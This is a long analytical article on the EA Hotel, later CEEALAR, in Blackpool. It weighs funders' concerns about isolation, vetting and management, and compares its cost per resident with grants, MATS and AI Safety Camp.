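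But Habryka considered the hotel more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended for grants, though unlikely to do a lot of harm. He expected it to attract young, dedicated people looking for guidance, who would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. Many would have failed to get jobs or grants and might be frustrated, which he thought could be quite justified. Living together far from everyone else, they might become a separate faction, and the distance would make disputes with the rest of the movement harder to settle. Dedicated groups also push people towards drastic decisions that they later regret. He usually thought that risk worth taking, but believed the other conditions at the hotel made it worse.

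He also criticised the hotel for seeking press coverage, and doubted that Colbourn wanted to run the place or had anyone else lined up to do it. He thought Colbourn could overcome all these problems. He leaned towards a grant that would keep the hotel open for a year, but was much less sure about paying for the building next door.

The hotel does not seem to have received such a grant that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report records $415,697 for 13 grantees, presumably not including the hotel. In late October, with its money nearly gone, the EA Hotel was still trying to resolve "one or two sticking points" with the fund and with EA Grants. Colbourn said this exchange with Habryka was largely why he had been over-optimistic about funding when he bought the neighbouring building.

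### Isolation and the press

Colbourn agreed that he had to watch for anyone gaining too much influence. But residents were older than Habryka supposed. They ranged in age from 20 to 40, with an average of about 28, and many were changing careers. They followed the same forums as everyone else and travelled to events in London, Oxford and continental Europe.

A former resident added that most people there had been in the movement for some time and had already formed their own views. Guests changed often because few wanted to spend two years in Blackpool. The resident felt more isolated at home in Australia than at the hotel, knew of no especially risky projects, and thought regular check-ins gave the manager a chance to steer people away from them. High turnover makes it harder for a faction to form, but it also means that each new group has to learn whom to trust, and often only the staff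 remember earlier problems.

Colbourn largely won the argument about the press. He said *The Economist* had approached the hotel while he was on holiday and published despite his request for more time. A reporter from *The Times* booked a telephone call, then arrived with a photographer when it was due to start. He let her in because the article would appear anyway and he wanted some influence over it. The hotel had since refused about twenty press requests, and few outsiders had applied for rooms. Habryka accepted that his criticism was mostly wrong, though he still thought something had gone wrong. Vollmer thought the hotel had done better than many young organisations, but considerably worse than most established EA organisations would have. Colbourn later admitted that he had missed a meeting with a communications adviser because he was overwhelmed by interest in the hotel.

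He also confirmed Habryka's doubts about management. He did not want to run the hotel long term, Alfrink was working on it part-time and about to leave, and the hotel could not recruit a full-time manager without secure funding. EA Grants offered to consider helping with a manager's salary once the hotel had money for its general costs, but by the time the hotel had that money, in 2020, EA Grants had closed. The leadership gap that Habryka identified lasted another six years, until CEEALAR announced Colbourn's successor in 2025.

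### Stricter vetting or a wider safety net

Another reader of Habryka's feedback wanted more careful checks on residents. The reader argued that the hotel was acting as a grantmaker by giving out free rooms, and that its applicants probably included more than the usual share of people who might do harm by accident. Habryka was hesitant because he thought a safety net works only if people trust it to catch them, including those who have criticised powerful organisations or whose last project failed spectacularly. Strict vetting would undermine that trust unless it almost never rejected good people and applicants could see this, and he thought such a system would be too hard to build. The reader agreed that small changes were better than large ones and suggested a public statement that the hotel welcomed criticism of influential people.

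A visitor commenting on *The case for the EA Hotel* proposed charging for rooms by default and waiving the fee for people whose projects met a minimum standard. The visitor had enjoyed a stay and wanted donors to support the hotel, but said that a few good results did not make loose selection cost-effective. Hits-based giving tolerates many failures, but a funder who can predict some of them still saves money by not funding those projects.

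CEEALAR now does much of its vetting after people arrive. Its 2025 appeal describes staff observing how residents think, work with others and respond to setbacks. This gives managers far better information than an application form does, but it means that residents who struggle or quarrel with the staff do so in front of the people who will decide whether they can stay. Some residents also depend on those people for food and an allowance. Colbourn has compared the hotel to student accommodation, but a student's landlord doesn't usually assess their academic work.

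CEEALAR's latest admissions page asks for "strategic alignment and dedication" and says that applicants' standing on the EA Forum doesn't matter. That is reassuring for unpopular applicants with good ideas, but the critic quoted in the contest thought exceptional ability was a more promising sign than exceptional commitment.

### What has happened since

Habryka's worst fears do not seem to have come true, at least publicly. CEEALAR has received grants from the movement's own funders and hosted courses for other organisations, rather than becoming a breakaway faction. A former resident who had seen little interpersonal drama at the hotel said that people there talked about professionalism more than people in the Bay Area did. Another, who stayed for about six months after the renaming, made at least three close friends and was still in regular contact with them half a year later. On CEEALAR's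 alumni page, one person credits the centre with getting them "out of a tough spot" when they were unexpectedly between projects, which is how Habryka hoped the safety net would work.

These accounts come from people who chose to write about their stays, and CEEALAR selected some of them for its own website. Someone who had a bad experience might not want to describe it in a small movement where they still hoped to find work.

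The clearest general statement about safety comes from a friend of Attila Ujvari, the director since 2025. The friend, who had visited several times, commented on that year's appeal. They acknowledged that mixing work and home can create difficult relationships, but wrote that "there has never been a serious issue around this" as far as they knew, and that the working and living areas are well separated. A visitor might not hear about a confidential complaint, and the friend had an interest in Ujvari's success.

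The public record includes one staffing problem, which contributed to EA Grants' refusal in 2019. Julia Wise of CEA wrote in a comment on the October 2019 appeal that she had repeatedly given Colbourn information about a situation she considered a problem. Colbourn said he had taken advice from prominent members of the movement and believed the matter was settled. He would have preferred CEA to tell him plainly what it required. Wise replied that funders should not issue ultimatums about an applicant's staff, and later clarified that she did not think anything had gone badly wrong. Neither disclosed what had happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the kind of trouble Habryka had in mind.

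Commenters in the same discussion raised a risk that exists even if everyone behaves well. One observed that if a couple in a shared flat break up, one of them will probably move out, but at the hotel both may stay because their work and housing are there. Another preferred the movement to resemble a professional association and warned against living with one's boss or funder. A former resident answered that conferences and online communities carry social risks too, and that having no community might lead people to drift from their values.

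CEEALAR planned to offer referrals for mental health support in 2026. It does not seem to have published a safeguarding policy, though it may have an internal one. Under an earlier version of CEEALAR's terms, CEA's community health team helped vet applicants, but a newer version does not include the team. If the team no longer helps with vetting, people who have criticised CEA may feel freer to apply, but the centre has lost an outside check by a team that may know about complaints from elsewhere in the movement.

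## How it compares with other ways of funding independent researchers

### One hire or ten residents

*$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* uses a rule of thumb that funding ten residents at £6,000 each is better than hiring one researcher for £60,000 if each resident has more than a 10% chance of being as good as the hire. The organiser called this "embarrassingly oversimplified". The rule assumes that residents who aren't as good as the hire achieve nothing, and that good researchers are all equally good.

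Dropping the first assumption raises the success rate that residents need. Let the hire's work be worth 1, and let p be the chance that a resident matches it. Suppose each resident also has a chance q of doing harm equal to d times the hire's good. Ten residents are then worth 10(p − qd) on average, which is more than the hire only if p is above 0.1 + qd. If one project in a hundred does ten times as much harm as the hire does good, the threshold doubles to 20%. Giving the hire the same risk lowers the threshold only to 19%, because the donor takes that risk once with a hire and ten times with residents.

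Exceptional researchers can change the comparison in either direction. The organiser would almost always choose one superb researcher over ten mediocre ones. If a donor can identify someone worth ten ordinary hires, all ten residents would have to be as good as an ordinary hire to match that person's value. But donors can rarely be so sure. If only one hire in ten turns out to be that good, the average hire is worth 1.9 ordinary ones. To match that, 19% of residents must be as good as an ordinary hire if none is exceptional. If one resident in a hundred is exceptional, only another 9% must be. A donor's guess about whether the hotel finds one such person in a hundred or none therefore matters about as much as their view of all the other residents.

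CEEALAR's 2026 budget implies only 4.4 residents per hire, which puts the basic threshold at 23%. The threshold rises to 33% if the example of harm is included, and to 43% if some hires are exceptional but no residents are.

The organiser also doubted that a hire was the right comparison, because the large EA organisations seemed to be meeting their funding targets already, while small projects were short of money. The organiser proposed comparing $172,000 for the hotel, enough for 18 months, with the same sum given at random to people and projects that EA Grants or the EA Meta Fund had supported. Nobody could make that comparison properly because, as Colbourn pointed out, neither programme had published an assessment of what its grantees produced, except for some larger, established projects.

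### Paying people directly

One reader of the contest said that whether to donate depended almost entirely on who was staying at the hotel, and that the published guest list had only a short paragraph on each person. The reader would rather give money to a particular resident, or to a fund where professional grantmakers would choose. Aaron Gertler, who worked at CEA, suggested that someone with $10,000 could read the list, offer the money to the person with the best-sounding project, and move on to the next if that person didn't need it. Vollmer leaned towards this approach because he thought some residents' projects were promising and others might do serious harm.

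Colbourn replied that donors can only choose from a list of guests if someone has brought the guests together. He compared funding the hotel to buying a venture capital firm's portfolio, and funding individuals to angel investing, where the investor has to examine each company. He said donors were welcome to cover one resident's costs, or to pay a resident more to expand a project elsewhere. This explains why bringing residents together is useful, but a donor with time to investigate could still do better by paying only the best resident and leaving others to fund the building. If every donor did that, the hotel would close and donors would no longer have its residents to choose from.

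Publishing a list of applicants for anyone to fund is risky because a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic donor. Colbourn thought the hotel's trustees provided some protection. With Vollmer's advice, he was also designing a logarithmic scoring system from −5 to +5. A score of +1 meant that a project did as much good as giving its cost to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Applicants would need at least +1, and more when rooms were scarce. Residents who fell below the required score would have three months to improve or change course. This is a low standard for donors who think AI safety research is far more valuable than cash transfers, but Colbourn expected the average project to score well above it.

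A fund can do the vetting too. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, argues that its staff hear about obscure projects, learn from thousands of applications and can process small grants cheaply. But unlike CEEALAR's staff, they don't usually see applicants at work. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, argued on CEEALAR's 2024 fundraising page that its staff can help when a project runs into problems, whereas a grantmaker hands over a lump sum. Cooper thought the centre could therefore take chances on more people. In late 2024, a Long-Term Future Fund manager partly agreed in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, acknowledging that being a grantee is often a poor experience and that mentoring and structure probably help trainees a lot.

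Funds can also pay in stages. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Long-Term Future Fund supported the researcher Logan Smith with $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team went on to publish work on finding interpretable features inside language models. CEEALAR's first commitment can be much smaller, since a six-week stay costs it roughly $2,000 to $2,800. Six weeks is long enough for staff to notice whether someone works hard and responds to criticism, but they may learn much less about whether the research is any good, particularly if they don't work in that field.

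The options for individuals changed in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, other funders had begun making many similar grants and its managers had other valuable work to do. Grants to individuals had also been legally awkward for CEA, which housed the fund. Its replacement accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. The new fund has no track record yet, but Giving What We Can expects to evaluate it in early 2027, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

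Beginners may still find grants hard to get. Zhang and colleagues reported that the old fund approved 19.3% of 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. By the end of that year, the Long-Term Future Fund was planning fewer grants to people starting their careers, because courses and fellowships were now training them. It wanted to fund more mid-career people and more graduates of training programmes. CEEALAR is looking for people at an earlier stage, so a donor who gives to a fund instead may support a different group.

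### Charging residents, or starting smaller

The commenter who doubted that the hotel changed what residents did also wanted it to charge them. Before tax, 13 weeks of work at $15 an hour would pay for a $7,900 year in Blackpool. Someone who did this would spend a fifth of their time earning the fee and the rest on their project. People who couldn't afford the fee could include it in a grant application, and the commenter thought grantmakers were better than hotel staff at judging projects.

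Colbourn answered that the hotel had to exist before residents could pay for it, and that it probably would not have started if it had charged everyone. It already asked people with salaries, or with enough money to live on for more than two years, to pay cost price. His first point is a good defence of a new project but a weaker one for a centre that opened in 2018. CEEALAR has since moved towards the commenter's position by charging residents up to £900 a month, depending on what they can afford.

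Applying for a grant to cover the fee is less practical for short visits. A first stay of six weeks costs about £1,250 at the top rate, far below the new fund's typical minimum. A $10,000 grant would cover more than eight months at that rate, so grants suit people who already know they want a long stay, but CEEALAR doesn't promise anyone a long stay at the start.

The same commenter argued that paying for projects does more good than paying for living expenses, because a project with no budget may stall. Colbourn asked what these project expenses were, given that people spend most of a salary on living costs anyway. He is largely right about people who read or write at a desk, but technical AI research can also need a lot of computing power, which free board does not provide.

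Another reader, who was donating to the hotel, relayed the objection that a shared house would have tested the idea more cheaply. Colbourn thought that splitting the same number of people among four houses would have produced less of a community. Donors had spent about £60,000 by then, which he did not consider much for an experiment of this size.

### What current programmes cost

In 2024 CEEALAR told donors that with 20 residents it could support each one for just under $1,000 a month, compared with an average of $5,500 for an independent researcher on a grant. Its 2026 budget works out to about $1,500 to $2,000 a month per resident. That is still far less than a typical grant stipend, which the Long-Term Future Fund put at about $100,000 a year, or $8,300 a month.

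A grantee can rent a home near colleagues, save money and support a family, while a CEEALAR resident gets a room in Blackpool and a small allowance. Many of the fund's grantees could have earned $200,000 to $500,000 a year as software engineers, and few people with that choice would accept CEEALAR's terms. CEEALAR saves donors a lot of money on people who are willing to live there, but that doesn't help a donor who wants to support someone who won't go.

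MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs people with experienced AI safety researchers, is even more generous. Fellows starting in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn 2026 programme. The stipend alone is three to four times CEEALAR's total spending per resident. Fellows also get housing, meals, travel and, on technical tracks, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Their mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and CEEALAR could not easily hire them whatever it paid.

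MATS, which has had 446 fellows, reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. But MATS chooses people who are already likely to succeed and gives no figures for similar applicants it rejected, so these results don't show how much the programme contributed. CEEALAR's claim that 80% of surveyed alumni work in EA has the same problem.

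AI Safety Camp spends far less per person. It puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for about three months. For its 11th edition, it asked donors for $40,000 to run 25 projects with two organisers, or $300,000 to run 40 projects and pay stipends. The larger sum would support more than 150 people, at most about $670 per person per month. Team members would get only $1,000 each for the whole programme, so they would have to pay most of their own living costs.

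The camp is also the only one of these programmes with an outside estimate of how many people it brings into the field. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published it in January 2024. They traced 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but never before it. Excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They estimated that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, that works out to $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and they gave $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range.

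AI Safety Camp paid for this assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, though Holton, who led the work, carried it out independently. The result also depends heavily on who counts as a convert. Four of the 24 people who answered a survey said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else among the 249 participants was converted, the rate falls to 1.6% and the cost per convert rises to between $37,500 and $187,500. Holton and Yagudin did not assess how good the new researchers were. People also disagree about which jobs should count, since AI Safety Camp lists alumni jobs at OpenAI but says it considers such jobs harmful on balance.

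CEEALAR has no comparable assessment, but its operations manager gave a potential donor figures in 2023 that allow a rough estimate. The manager said that at least half of about 200 past guests were still working in EA cause areas, and guessed that at least a third of those could not have started or continued without the hotel. That makes about 33 people. The project had spent about £640,000 by October 2023, not counting the building, or about £19,000 ($25,000) per person. This is within the range for AI Safety Camp, but it relies on a staff member's guess, includes every EA cause, and counts people who were already in the movement and managed to stay. The manager estimated that only about ten alumni were in high-impact roles, which would be £64,000 each even if all ten owed their careers to the hotel.

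| Programme | Cost per person-month | What the monthly figure covers | Cost per person entering the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEEALAR, 2026 budget | $1,500–2,000 | Housing, food, staff, some stipends | About $25,000, from staff guesses; not independently assessed |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2024 | $8,300 | Stipend only | |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400, plus up to $16,000 for computing | Stipend and computing; housing, meals, travel and mentors are extra | |
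| AI Safety Camp, request for 11th edition | Up to $670 | Organisers and small stipends; no housing | $12,000–30,000, assessed by Arb Research for the camp |

Some people use several of these programmes in turn. More than two-thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort used to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund afterwards. CEEALAR could also house and feed someone in Blackpool while they take part in AI Safety Camp, which does not provide a room or meals. Each programme might then claim that person's entire later career as its own result.

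### Structured fellowships or open stays

When CEEALAR asked in 2025 whether it should favour structured programmes or open-ended stays, the four voters who explained their choice split evenly. One supporter of structure, a commenter called gergo, thought it depended on how self-directed people were. He said a curriculum might help a young person changing careers much more than someone already working full-time on a project. He added that a self-contained programme gives funders a better idea of what they are paying for. CEEALAR agreed, and said some residents drift with too little structure.

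A commenter called SecularSquirrel thought CEEALAR would lose what made it valuable if it copied the fellowships. The commenter said there were already plenty of fellowships, but few places where people could work "without constantly performing for funders". Such places would help researchers whose ideas take months to show results, and people who need time and company to decide what to do. Some residents would slack off, but the commenter thought CEEALAR could accept that if it kept costs low and took in as many people as possible, since more residents meant more chances of finding an exceptional one.

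The proposed fellowship might not reduce those chances much. The average stay in 2025 was about two and a half to three months, based on 15 to 20 people in the building at a time and 66 residents by late November. That is close to the fellowship's planned length, so each room would serve a similar number of people. The main differences are that a fellowship has fixed dates and needs more staff time. Applications for the January 2027 MATS programme closed more than four months before it began, which doesn't help someone whose job or grant has just ended.

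Cooper, the former trustee, was happy for CEEALAR to run regular fellowships but did not want them to replace open stays. He thought an AI safety fellowship risked tying the centre to the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe within a few years, which he considered a niche view even within EA. CEEALAR replied that it was not committed to any such timeline. Cooper accepted that it might have to follow funders' priorities for a while to stay open.

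Chris Leong voted for structure, arguing that CEEALAR would learn more by trying something new, but warned it against becoming "a knock-off MATS". Another commenter welcomed imitations because MATS's bar was now so high that people who narrowly missed it needed somewhere else to show they could do valuable work. A commenter called Ryan, whom CEEALAR treated in its reply as speaking for MATS, offered resources and accreditation for a version in Blackpool, and CEEALAR said it would be delighted. Distance would not necessarily prevent this, since some MATS mentors already work with their fellows remotely.

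gergo went further and argued that a second MATS would be worth having even if it did exactly the same thing equally well, because the field had many talented people whom nobody was reaching. He pointed to the careers organisations that had sprung up alongside 80,000 Hours. Leong replied that each of those had found its own niche. gergo still thought duplication was useful, but only while funders had more money than they could spend well. If MATS itself were short of money, he would generally rather give it the next dollar than fund a newer copy.

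Money may soon be less of a constraint. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations from people who became rich through AI, and argues that the field has many training programmes but too few organisations to employ the people they train. EA Funds was raising money to start such organisations, so it had an interest in making this argument. If it is right, a programme modelled on MATS would mostly produce more applicants for the same jobs, and CEEALAR would do more good by housing people trying to start organisations, as it did with the organisers of ML4Good's British branch.
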